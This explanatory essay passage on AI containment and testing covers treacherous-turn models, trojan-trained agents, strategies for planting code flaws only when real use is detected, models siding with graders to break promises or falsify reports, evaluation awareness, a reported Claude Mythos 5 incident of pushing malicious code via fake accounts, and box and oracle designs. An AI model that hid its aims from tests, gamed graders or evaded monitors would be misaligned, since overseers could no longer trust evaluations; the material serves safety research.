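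Another objection was that the two choices leave out other ways of saving lives. Medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, or people might preserve their bodies at low temperatures in the hope of later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait. But he thought that research on ageing had been slow and that very few people choose preservation. If general AI were to be delayed, he preferred a late pause, partly because earlier AI systems might speed up medical research in the meantime.

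Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Most of them could then expect to be alive in 50 years, and it might make sense to spend those 50 years making the launch safer. Including future generations could also justify waiting. In a 2003 paper, he counted them and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

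## Does good behaviour in the box show that release is safe?

Passing a sandbox test is no evidence of safety if unsafe AIs pass as often as safe ones. But an AI that hides its aims may still slip occasionally, so a pass can be some evidence. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much. Suppose developers are 50% confident that their AI is safe, and that safe AIs pass the test 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 such AIs, 500 are safe and 495 of those pass. If unsafe AIs pass 10% of the time, 50 of them also pass, so a pass raises the developers' confidence to 495 out of 545, or about 91%. If unsafe AIs hide their aims and pass 95% of the time, 475 of them pass, and confidence rises only to 495 out of 970, or about 51%.

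Making the test more accurate for safe AIs would hardly help. Even if every safe AI passed, the second figure would still be about 51%. Repeating the test would help a little if the results were independent. Ten passes in a row would then raise confidence to 60%, and it would take 56 to reach the 91% that a single pass gives when unsafe AIs cannot hide their aims. But the results would probably not be independent, because an AI that hid its aims in one test could use the same method in the next.

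Developers would still learn a good deal from a failure. When unsafe AIs hide, 25 of them and five safe AIs fail, so an AI that fails has an 83% chance of being unsafe.

An AI can hide its aims only if it has some awareness of being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, divide this awareness into a general understanding of how developers train, test and use the AI, and an ability to tell whether it is in a test on a particular occasion. An AI could know a great deal about testing and still be unable to tell whether a message came from a customer or an examiner.

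A system can behave misleadingly well in tests without planning or intending to deceive. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of researchers who bred digital organisms and wanted to avoid fast replicators. The researchers checked replication rates during certain test periods, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast at all other times. In another example, people trained a simulated robot hand by judging its attempts to grasp an object, and it learned to look as if it was grasping the object. In both cases, the selection process favoured whatever passed the check.

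### The shopkeeper game

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggested building toy models of the common arguments about AI so that people could analyse them without loaded words such as "autonomy", "consciousness" and "intentionality". When an argument uses such words, a sceptic can deny that a machine intends anything without considering what it would do. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's co-author on the oracle paper, offered a model of the treacherous turn that uses only rewards, abilities and knowledge. He took the setting from the video game *The Legend of Zelda: A Link to the Past*.

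In Armstrong's game, an agent called L moves around a grid. L gets reward from hearts and loses a little for each turn without one. A shopkeeper called S wants L to put crystals in a hole, and rewards L for them using a machine that produces hearts. L could get more hearts by operating the machine itself, which researchers call wireheading. To prevent this, S puts a barrier of ice around himself and the machine. S also has a button that kills L and resets it, making it lose many hearts.

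The map has a bow whose arrows can break the ice and kill S. S can't simply keep L away from the bow, because L needs it to reach the crystals that are behind ice. As long as S can stop L, L does best by delivering crystals. Once L can kill S before S can react, L does best by shooting S and taking hearts from the machine, even though its goal of getting hearts hasn't changed.

Armstrong noticed that the precautions make misbehaviour harder but also worse. Without the ice and the button, L would walk to the machine and S would lose some crystals, but with them, L has to kill S to get the most hearts.

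On such a simple map, S could stay safe by never letting L bring the bow within range. Armstrong thought the real world offers too many routes to power for a rule like this. So he imagined that one sequence of ten moves kills S, that many similar sequences help L collect crystals, and that S cannot tell the deadly sequence from the others in advance. L must then know which sequence is deadly and want to use it, S must be unaware of this, and L must know that S is unaware.

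Armstrong also considered how an agent with nothing to hide could become deceptive. In this scenario, L changes by random mutation, and S makes more copies of the versions that please him. S can read and test L's code but cannot understand all of it. Suppose L collects crystals faster by being rude to other agents, but S shuts down any version he finds to be rude. The most successful versions are then those whose rudeness comes from code that S finds hard to interpret. Selection therefore favours concealment, which can later hide more dangerous aims until one version is strong enough to overcome S.

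This argument has seven stated assumptions, and the later ones are the most doubtful. Selection would plausibly favour hidden rudeness, but it is less clear that small deceptions would grow into large ones without S catching any of them. The model describes a treacherous turn without mentioning intentions, as Tallinn wanted, but it does not estimate how likely one is.

### Trazzi's playable version

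Michaël Trazzi turned Armstrong's description into a program in which a learning agent plays the role of L. Each game lasts 200 turns. For the first 100, L has an ordinary bow whose shots kill the shopkeeper half the time. It then receives a "bow of light" that never misses. L gains one point for a heart. It loses ten points for shooting at the shopkeeper and missing, 100 for trying to use the heart machine while he is alive, and a tenth of a point for most other moves.

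When L should turn follows from these numbers. A shot with the ordinary bow loses an average of five points in penalties, while a heart is worth only one point. With the bow of light, the penalty for missing no longer matters.

Trazzi trained L with Q-learning, which uses experience to estimate the value of each move in each situation. During the first 1,000 games, L learned to earn hearts by delivering crystals and gradually discovered that it could kill the shopkeeper. After 2,000 games, it had learned to deliver crystals until it received the bow of light and then kill the shopkeeper.

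Readers disagreed about whether this was a real treacherous turn. One objected that L had learned the strategy by misbehaving many times in training. In a real treacherous turn, the AI would predict the benefit of misbehaving before it had done anything suspicious. The reader thought the program better matched AI researcher Ben Goertzel's prediction that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it learns to deceive people. Readers also wanted L to become more powerful through its own development, instead of being given a better weapon.

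Trazzi replied that one could think of the first 1,999 games as taking place in L's mind before it made its real decisions in the last one. But he accepted that L had not modelled the shopkeeper or concealed any intentions, and that the program was only a step towards illustrating the idea.

His reply makes more sense for an AI that plans. *AI Risk Demos* describes an earlier game of Armstrong's, in which an agent gets a reward for pushing a single block into a hole. A camera ends the game when one block goes in, but the agent can use another block to obstruct the camera's view and then push in several. One agent took perhaps 100,000 trials to learn this trick, so anyone watching would have had plenty of warning. An agent with an accurate model of the grid could instead simulate the moves and find the trick before ever trying it.

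The amount of planning could also change the result. An agent that simulated 1,000 possibilities might usually choose an honest plan, while the same agent, given only the extra computing power to simulate 10,000, might usually choose the trick. These figures are illustrative, but they make Bostrom's example of the electrodes more concrete.

### Did neural networks learn the turn?

Trazzi's agent used a simple table of values, while most modern systems use neural networks. In *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, tried to reproduce his result with a network that learns by trial and error.

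They found that the original agent had memorised a sequence of moves. The game was the same every time, so this was enough to win, but the agent failed badly if it started from a different square. They therefore varied the positions of L and the other objects. They also changed the rewards so that killing the shopkeeper with the bow of light always gave a larger reward than delivering crystals.

The networks did not learn the treacherous turn without help. Even the crystal task was hard for them, and a network that had learned it stopped exploring. It kept delivering crystals after it received the bow of light, although killing the shopkeeper would have earned it more reward.

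The researchers then deliberately trained a network to show the behaviour. They borrowed a method from trojan attacks, in which an attacker gives a network a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, and used the bow of light as the trigger. The network trained on eight copies of the game at once. Four had no bow and rewarded only the crystal task, while the other four provided the bow from the start and rewarded only killing the shopkeeper and using his machine. A variant restricted L's starting positions to ones where killing the shopkeeper earned more reward. The researchers also trained a network to imitate a program they had written to carry out the turn.

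They ran each network for 100 games in each of three conditions. A game counted as a success if L left the shopkeeper alone whenever it lacked the bow of light and shot at him once it had the bow.

| Training method | No bow of light | Bow from the start | Bow partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Trojan, restricted starts | 100% | 97% | 75% |
| Imitation | 100% | 98% | 89% |

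Ashcraft and colleagues also used a game from Google DeepMind in which an agent can take a shortcut across a forbidden square. A supervisor punishes this when he is present. When he was present in half the training games, the agent learned to take the shortcut only in his absence, with 100% accuracy. The researchers do not count this as a true treacherous turn either, because the training taught the agent both behaviours. This case is closer to one, however, because any part-time supervisor might create the same rewards by accident.

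That the networks didn't learn the treacherous turn unaided is weak evidence against Bostrom. They failed because they never discovered the better strategy, and we can infer little from that about a system that can plan. The networks that were trained to make the turn do support his point about testing, because an inspector who never gave them the bow of light would have seen good behaviour in every game.

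### Testing as a strategic interaction

Kovařík and colleagues argue that developers should treat a test as a game between the tester and the AI. In their main example, a company has built a coding assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance it is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers do not want. A misaligned assistant's goal is to plant security flaws in the code it writes. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it finds no flaws. If it is released, customers use it 10,000 times.

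A simple safety argument treats the assistant like a faulty machine. If a misaligned assistant planted flaws in 1% of its tasks, whatever the circumstances, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>. Passing them all would reduce the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

But a strategic assistant can choose when to plant flaws. If it always recognises a test, it can behave perfectly until release and plant them afterwards. A pass then leaves the chance of misalignment at 50%. The tests can still show the assistant's minimum level of ability, though it might be hiding more.

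The company does better if the assistant cannot distinguish tests from real use. The assistant must then choose a single probability, p, of planting a flaw in any task. Suppose it cares only about how many flaws it plants after release. Its expected number is

10,000 × p × (1 − p)<sup>1,000</sup>,

which is highest when p is 1/1,001. The assistant then has about a 37% chance of passing, and plants about ten flaws if it does. If an aligned assistant always passes, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 27%. The tests also restrain a misaligned assistant that gets through, because it had to keep its rate of misbehaviour low to have a chance of release.

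In the same model, an assistant that valued each honest task even a thousandth as much as a planted flaw would plant no flaws. It would still be misaligned, but it would be harmless as long as it could not tell when it was safe to misbehave.

Suppose instead that the tests look completely realistic, but one real task in a hundred contains a clue that could never appear in a test. The assistant can plant flaws only in those tasks and behave well whenever it is unsure whether a task is real. It passes every test and still plants about 100 flaws, ten times as many as before. More tests would not catch it. With 1,000 tests, this is the assistant's best strategy if such clues appear in more than about one real task in 1,000. Adding tests lowers that threshold, because it makes misbehaving without a clue riskier.

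The result is different if tests often contain clues that they are tests, but real tasks rarely contain such clues. An assistant that sees no clue can then infer that it is probably in real use, and may risk misbehaving. Some tests will also lack clues, so the company has a chance of catching it, and more tests can improve that chance.

All these cases assume that the company can recognise a flaw. If the assistant can plant flaws that look like honest mistakes, or that nobody notices, it will always prefer this to behaving well, so the tests would select for subtle harm.

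Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying such simple models directly to real systems. They also consider several objections to their approach. Some people expect that companies will always be able to make tests realistic enough. But more capable AI will both help people build realistic tests and be better at recognising them, and nobody yet knows which effect will be larger. Others would wait for clearer evidence of scheming before worrying about it, but successful scheming might leave none, and solutions could take years to develop.

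A third objection, closer to Bostrom's position, is that testing will fail for superintelligence, so better tests will create a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this inconclusive. Their model supports part of the worry, since a more capable AI would probably notice more clues. It also gives testers the practical aim of removing clues from real use as well as from tests.

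### Models that side with their grader

Researchers have begun to look for this sort of behaviour in language models. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

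Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

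The researchers could instead have stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a model might recognise this as a test. When they tried it with GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between the grader's and users' preferences as a test and wrote the code users preferred.

They applied their method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing the work. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, but only 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version also showed a much larger gap in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify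 regulatory reports.

The effect extended to morally unimportant matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models became more inclined to follow the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership as training continued. Their preferences between users and leadership changed much less. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests were also more sensitive to the grader. For one feature of coding style, cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

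A developer who tested the late version of o3 while it believed that honesty would be rewarded would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. An unsafe model could get a high pass rate this way in the calculation at the start of this section. But a model that sides with a grader isn't necessarily preparing a treacherous turn. It might simply value the grader's approval and have no plan to act differently later, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal, as Bostrom's AI does. The method does not distinguish the two. Either way, the good behaviour may not continue when nobody is grading it.

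The evidence for the trend comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also tested intermediate versions without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have drawn attention to honesty, which could explain why both copies of the early version broke their promises less often than the model had before it read any documents.

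### Awareness of testing is not deception

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its intended goals. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the American level within a few months.

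The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. It does not show that the model was certain, changed its behaviour or tried to mislead anyone. To know how well the model could distinguish tests from real use, we would also need to know how often it suspects a test when real customers use it. If that rate were also 96%, its suspicion would not help it choose when to misbehave.

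The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, an earlier Claude model privately considered that it was in a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations but revealed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. A model may stay silent because it has no reason to mention its suspicion, not because it is hiding it. Either way, developers can't measure awareness just by reading what the model writes.

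A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for a safety test if it changes the result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness from its effect on behaviour, and notes that Anthropic allows Claude to say that it suspects a test but encourages it to behave the same way regardless. Anthropic examined transcripts of Mythos 5.2 using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of them, a judging model connected awareness of a test to a specific choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how large these effects were, or whether they made the model behave better or worse.

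Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. In both, an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was meant to measure improved its performance a lot if the description was correct, and worsened it a lot if the description was wrong. Some of the models may therefore have failed because they had guessed the test's purpose incorrectly.

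A small experiment on another model had a more worrying result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. The line announced a test but also hinted at what it measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. The author did the work in a few days and called it very tentative.

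A model can also behave badly because it believes that its situation isn't real. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

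Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation. This fits the calculation above, in which a failure is still informative when a pass provides little evidence. Good results are harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test.

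A test can lose its value without any deception. Kovařík and colleagues describe a biology test in which Claude 3.7 planned to give wrong answers because it had read that a high score would prevent its deployment. It then concluded that this was probably a test of its ethics, and answered correctly. Nothing in this example suggests a secret long-term goal, but the model's good behaviour depended on its noticing the test, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

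### Evidence besides behaviour

If an AI can adjust its behaviour to suit its judges, developers need evidence that it is less able to adjust, such as its internal activity. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama 3.3 70B with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal signals. The probes could separate test prompts from real ones, which suggests that the model represents the difference. A developer could use such a probe to find out which tests a model represents as artificial, even if its output never mentions this.

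Even an imperfect probe for deception would be more useful. Suppose one raised an alarm for 60% of unsafe AIs that hide their aims and for 5% of safe ones. If an AI passed the behavioural test and the probe raised no alarm, the developers' confidence would rise from 51% to about 71%. This assumes that AIs that are good at faking good behaviour in the test are not also better at evading the probe.

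That assumption might fail because, as Kovařík and colleagues point out, an advanced AI might learn to make its internal activity less informative, though this may be harder than passing an ordinary test. They also cite a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning. The model learned to hide the signs of that reasoning but kept behaving badly. Training a model against a probe could therefore destroy the probe's value as evidence.

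Training history is another source of evidence. Højmark and colleagues learned more by comparing versions of o3 across a training run than they could have from the last version alone. The testing organisation Apollo Research also argues for earlier access. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it points to recent incidents that arose well before the final version of a model existed, so tests of that version could not have caught them. It recommends placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees, so that they could examine the company's monitoring and its response to warning signs as well as the model.

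Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models. It draws on assessments of the models themselves, the training processes that produced them, experiments with training designed to make models misaligned, and experience with earlier models.

Bostrom's objection applies most strongly to evidence from experience with earlier models. The researchers in his sandbox story also trusted a new system because weaker ones had turned out well. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in its report, warning that a model's relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also warns that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

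## How would the proposed containers work?

Bostrom's book says much more about why a box might fail than about how to build one. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) addresses how to build a container in which researchers could safely test an AGI whose abilities and motives they did not know. Babcock and colleagues see containment as the work of ensuring that people can still switch the computer off, an ability that had reassured some commentators. The AI must be unable to tamper with its surroundings, and the testers' observations must be accurate.

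Their main example is an AI that plays Super Mario Brothers and has no objective except a high score. It begins by running and jumping, then explores everything else that affects the score, including the game's bugs, which are as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours. Human players have used such bugs to skip levels and even to run their own code, which can raise the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number the score field can hold. If the software that reports the score to the AI can handle larger numbers, the AI can still gain by reaching the computer that runs the game. There it might discover the internet and other games of Mario with low scores.

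This AI has exactly the goal its developers gave it and never pretends otherwise. The box fails because the game is part of it, and nobody built the game to withstand this kind of player.

Running an AI to see whether it would exploit such a flaw is risky, because a capable AI could do the damage during the test. Babcock and colleagues conclude that the tests needed to show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. Developers might not even know they were running such a test, since the first system with human-level intelligence could emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks. A container therefore has to stay secure around an AI much more intelligent than anyone expected.

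### Six requirements

First, the container must have no unintended channels. Developers should know exactly what their system interacts with. This rules out an internet connection and less obvious routes such as radio interference, deleted files that remain on a disk, and information left over from an earlier test.

The second is trustworthy logs. If a programmer pauses the AI and inspects it, the display should show the computation that actually ran, and the AI should have no control over that record. The third is reliable checks, made while the AI is running, that stop it if it goes outside its assigned part of the computer. These are Bostrom's tripwires with the added condition that the AI must not be able to remove them or study them closely, even if it can examine the rest of its own workings.

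The other three requirements resemble good laboratory practice. Testers should be able to reproduce a result by running the AI again on the same inputs, with all randomness coming from a recorded starting number. They should be able to reset the hardware completely, so the AI must never be able to rewrite the low-level software in the machine's components. Experiments that share a machine should be unable to exchange information.

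Most of these requirements protect the measurements as well as the outside world. Disconnecting the computer from every network helps protect the outside world but does nothing to keep the logs accurate. Later usage reflects both purposes, as when *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines an AI sandbox as a "bounded, instrumented assurance environment". Reproducibility could be especially useful against an AI that behaves well only during tests. Testers could repeat a run with a single clue changed, such as a sign that the situation is artificial, and attribute any difference in behaviour to that clue.

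No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. Programming languages that prevent memory errors, operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines each met some, but all had known weaknesses. Babcock and colleagues proposed nesting such tools inside one another, so that the AI could reach an outer layer only after breaching the ones inside it. Detectors in the outer layers, where the AI would have trouble finding them, would alert the developers to a breach in time to shut the AI down. Without detectors, an AI with unlimited attempts could keep trying until it escaped.

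Layers of software offer little protection against the answers and logs that people read. For these, the container can only enforce a policy that the developers choose. Babcock and colleagues advise against two-way conversation with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence, and above a higher level they would treat even log files with great care. They do not specify either level. The caution about logs is a serious limit, because providing logs is a large part of the container's purpose.

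### How much containment would developers accept?

Earlier proposals, such as Yampolskiy's one-bit answers, assumed the AI would be superintelligent and sacrificed most of its usefulness. Babcock and colleagues thought that competitive projects would refuse to give up so much, so they sorted measures by how much they would burden a project. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium containment makes the AI noticeably slower or harder to develop, and heavy containment severely limits its performance or usefulness. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) gives examples of each level and describes who might use them.

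| Containment | Examples | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes | Projects that do not expect human-level AI, but want to keep one contained until they notice it |
| Medium | Stopping the AI from building up information about its researchers, outside supervision with regular drills, specialised hardware | Projects that know their AI may be near human level |
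| Heavy | A few yes-or-no answers, homomorphic encryption, a very inaccessible data centre | Superintelligence |

They expected responsible developers to accept medium containment if it kept costs within the same order of magnitude. In a race, heavy containment would leave a developer behind. But the containment an AI needs depends on what it can do, so it may need more than its developer can use without falling behind rivals.

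The 2017 guidelines divide containment into seven problems: modelling the threat, balancing security against usability, choosing mechanisms, managing sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and preventing one failure from bringing down the whole system. The threat model uses Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers" to match abilities with dangers. An AI good at hacking calls for stronger software barriers, while one good at social manipulation calls for tighter limits on whom it can talk to. The team found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they examined had had a critical vulnerability discovered in the previous two years, so they recommended combining different kinds of tools, which are less likely to share a flaw.

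Managing sensitive information means deciding what the AI is allowed to learn. Facts about its researchers, books on psychology and manuals for its own hardware could help it escape. Light containment would leave such material out of the AI's data. Medium containment would confine the AI to a virtual world with few clues about ours, much as some AI systems learn only from Atari games. Heavy containment would need a mathematical guarantee that the virtual world revealed nothing important, but such a guarantee may be impossible to obtain.

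This restriction is a problem for Bostrom's larger plan, which was to use boxing to protect researchers while they worked on an AI's goals. One approach to that work is to have the AI learn human values, which requires a great deal of information about people, but the same information would help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues hoped that some subset of the information would be enough for learning values but too little for manipulation, and they left this for later research.

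The guidelines also divided tripwires into two kinds. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the AI's thoughts, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire responds to something programmers can detect without understanding those thoughts, such as a change in the AI's own code. In 2017 nobody knew what algorithms an advanced AI would use, so the guidelines recommended starting with technical tripwires. The probes researchers have since built to read a model's internal signals are a step towards semantic ones.

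People remain a weak point. Only a few staff would need to deal with the AI directly, so a laboratory could select and train them carefully. But an employee might still release the AI for ideological reasons, developers might switch off a tripwire that kept giving false alarms, and a researcher might disable something important to get round an inconvenient restriction. Babcock and colleagues agreed with Bostrom that containment was no long-term solution. They wanted to use it to test AIs until researchers had one that shared human values and accepted correction, and so would not need a container. They describe a prototype in their guidelines but do not report building it.

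### Two safer oracles

Even if the container is perfect, what the AI tells people can still be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) focused on this problem in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (also circulated as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*). They assumed that the box was perfect, the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. One of their two designs removes the oracle's motive to give such an answer, and the other removes its ability to do so.

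The first is the counterfactual oracle. Suppose an investor asks it to predict a company's profit. The oracle writes down a number without knowing whether anyone will read it. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, the system hides the prediction, and an automatic judge waits for the actual profit and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down before the investor reads the prediction. An answer that persuaded the investor to release the oracle would gain it nothing, because it earns rewards only when no one reads its answer.

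The reward can be written as

R = I<sub>E</sub> × S(F, o),

where I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the prediction is hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the actual profit, o is the prediction and S measures accuracy. A simple choice for S is −(F − o)<sup>2</sup>, a penalty equal to the square of the error. If the profit is equally likely to be 10 or 20, a prediction of 15 always incurs a penalty of 25, while a prediction of 20 incurs 0 or 100, an average of 50. The oracle therefore does best by giving the average. But because only hidden predictions count, it gives the average for a world in which nobody reads its answer.

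Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw a prediction, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, their reaction changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, the correct hidden prediction is 6, but publishing it changes the profit to 4.2 + 3.6, or 7.8. As the network trained, its error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

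An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published predictions could have said 10.5 instead, and the profit would then have been 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. This prediction would be accurate partly because the oracle helped to make it true, and a more capable oracle could use the same kind of influence to do harm. The counterfactual oracle is somewhat less accurate about our world, but it has no reason to change it.

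The oracle can answer only questions that an automatic system can score. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be willing to test the treatment whenever the system hides the answer. The oracle also learns only from hidden predictions, so if the system hid one prediction in 100, the oracle would need about 100,000 runs to learn from 1,000 hidden ones. The judge must be immune to manipulation. When an answer is hidden, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world shaped by the second's answer.

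In *Contest*, a 2019 post, Armstrong offered $1,000 for useful questions to put to either oracle. One entrant suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best future posts on a forum for AI safety research, which would give researchers the results early. Another reader objected that a long text from the future might come from a dangerous AI that had arisen in the meantime. A partial remedy from the discussion was to stop using oracles for a while after each hidden answer, so that influence could not pass back through a long chain of predictions.

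Rewarding an AI for something does not guarantee that the AI will want it. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an oracle that ignored every effect of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody yet knows how to train one. The counterfactual oracle is a form of Bostrom's incentive methods and, like them, needs some success at motivation selection.

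The low-bandwidth oracle's safety depends less on its motives. It must choose its answer from a short list, and people make sure beforehand that nothing on the list could lead to its release. In *Contest*, Armstrong imagined a funder with a million possible AI safety projects. The oracle names one team, the funder picks another at random, and both receive money for a year. If the funder judges that the oracle's team did better, the oracle gets its reward. If results were perfectly predictable, a project better than 90% of the others would win about nine times in ten, so the oracle would do best by naming the strongest. The funder doesn't have to define a good project in advance.

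A choice among a million names carries about 20 bits, far more than Yampolskiy's one bit. The arrangement is safe only if the list contains no harmful choice, which is hard to ensure if the projects could have large effects. The oracle's goal must also concern only the current question, or it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Because people always see its answer, the oracle can also make some answers come true. If it predicts that a share will rise, investors may buy the share and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing.

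Splitting a long answer between oracles can bring back the danger. Suppose people consider any five-bit message safe but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs ten bits. They could safely get five bits from each of two oracles if they can check the first half before asking for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, they have in effect accepted a ten-bit message, which nobody has judged to be safe.

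### The nuclear plant as a model

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) combined the known ideas about boxing into one idealised container, leaving aside what it would cost to build. Turchin modelled its structure on nuclear power plants and arranged its defences in four levels. A plant keeps its chain reaction at a steady, useful level and stops it as soon as it starts to rise, rather than letting it grow without limit and then trying to contain the explosion. Turchin wanted developers to control an AI's ability to improve itself in the same way.

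| Level | In a nuclear plant | In Turchin's container |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reactor design that limits the reaction | An AI design that limits the harm if something goes wrong |
| 2 | Detectors and emergency control rods | Monitors that stop the AI if it turns against its owners or begins to improve itself |
| 3 | A concrete containment building | Isolation from the outside world |
| 4 | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Measures to stop an AI that has escaped |

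Turchin put most of his hope in the second level. He thought that if developers needed the third, they had probably failed already, and he gave isolation only about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI.

The second level depends on Ben Goertzel's idea that an AI cannot hide its thoughts until it decides to, so the decision itself should be visible, perhaps for only a millisecond. An automatic monitor could catch that decision if the AI reasoned in a form that outsiders could read. But training can also produce concealment gradually, as when OpenAI penalised a model's deceptive reasoning and the model learned to hide it. There may then be no single moment of decision to catch.

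No level is perfect, so every use of the AI carries some risk. Turchin called each use an "AI-tick" and proposed rationing them. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely is 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 90%. For 10,000 uses it is about 37%, and for 100,000 it is less than 1 in 20,000. A self-driving car, which makes decisions every second for years, would need to be far more reliable than that, but an oracle that people consulted only about a few great problems, such as ageing, might not.

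Developers could get more from a limited number of uses by having the powerful AI produce weaker tools. In Turchin's example, they ask it once for a specialised program that searches for life-extending drugs, then run the program as often as they like. They use the powerful AI less often this way, but its answer is much longer. A whole computer program from an untrusted AI is a very risky answer by the standards of the low-bandwidth oracle, and somebody would have to check it thoroughly before running it.

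The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Turchin argues that combining weak defences can achieve such figures because their probabilities of failure multiply. Four independent layers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in 10,000. Even 30 independent measures that each fail 90% of the time would all fail together only about 4% of the time.

These calculations assume that the failures are independent. Turchin cites Yudkowsky, who objects to such multiplication partly because a sufficiently powerful agent may get through every stage. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI is strong enough to defeat all 30 measures. The overall chance of failure is then 5% plus 4% of the remaining 95%, or about 9%, and adding more measures of the same kind cannot bring it below 5%. Turchin accepts that his container would not hold a superintelligence. He guesses that an AI equal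 to about ten people working together might be both useful and controllable, and that one equal to more than 1,000 would not be, but he describes the first figure as intuitive.

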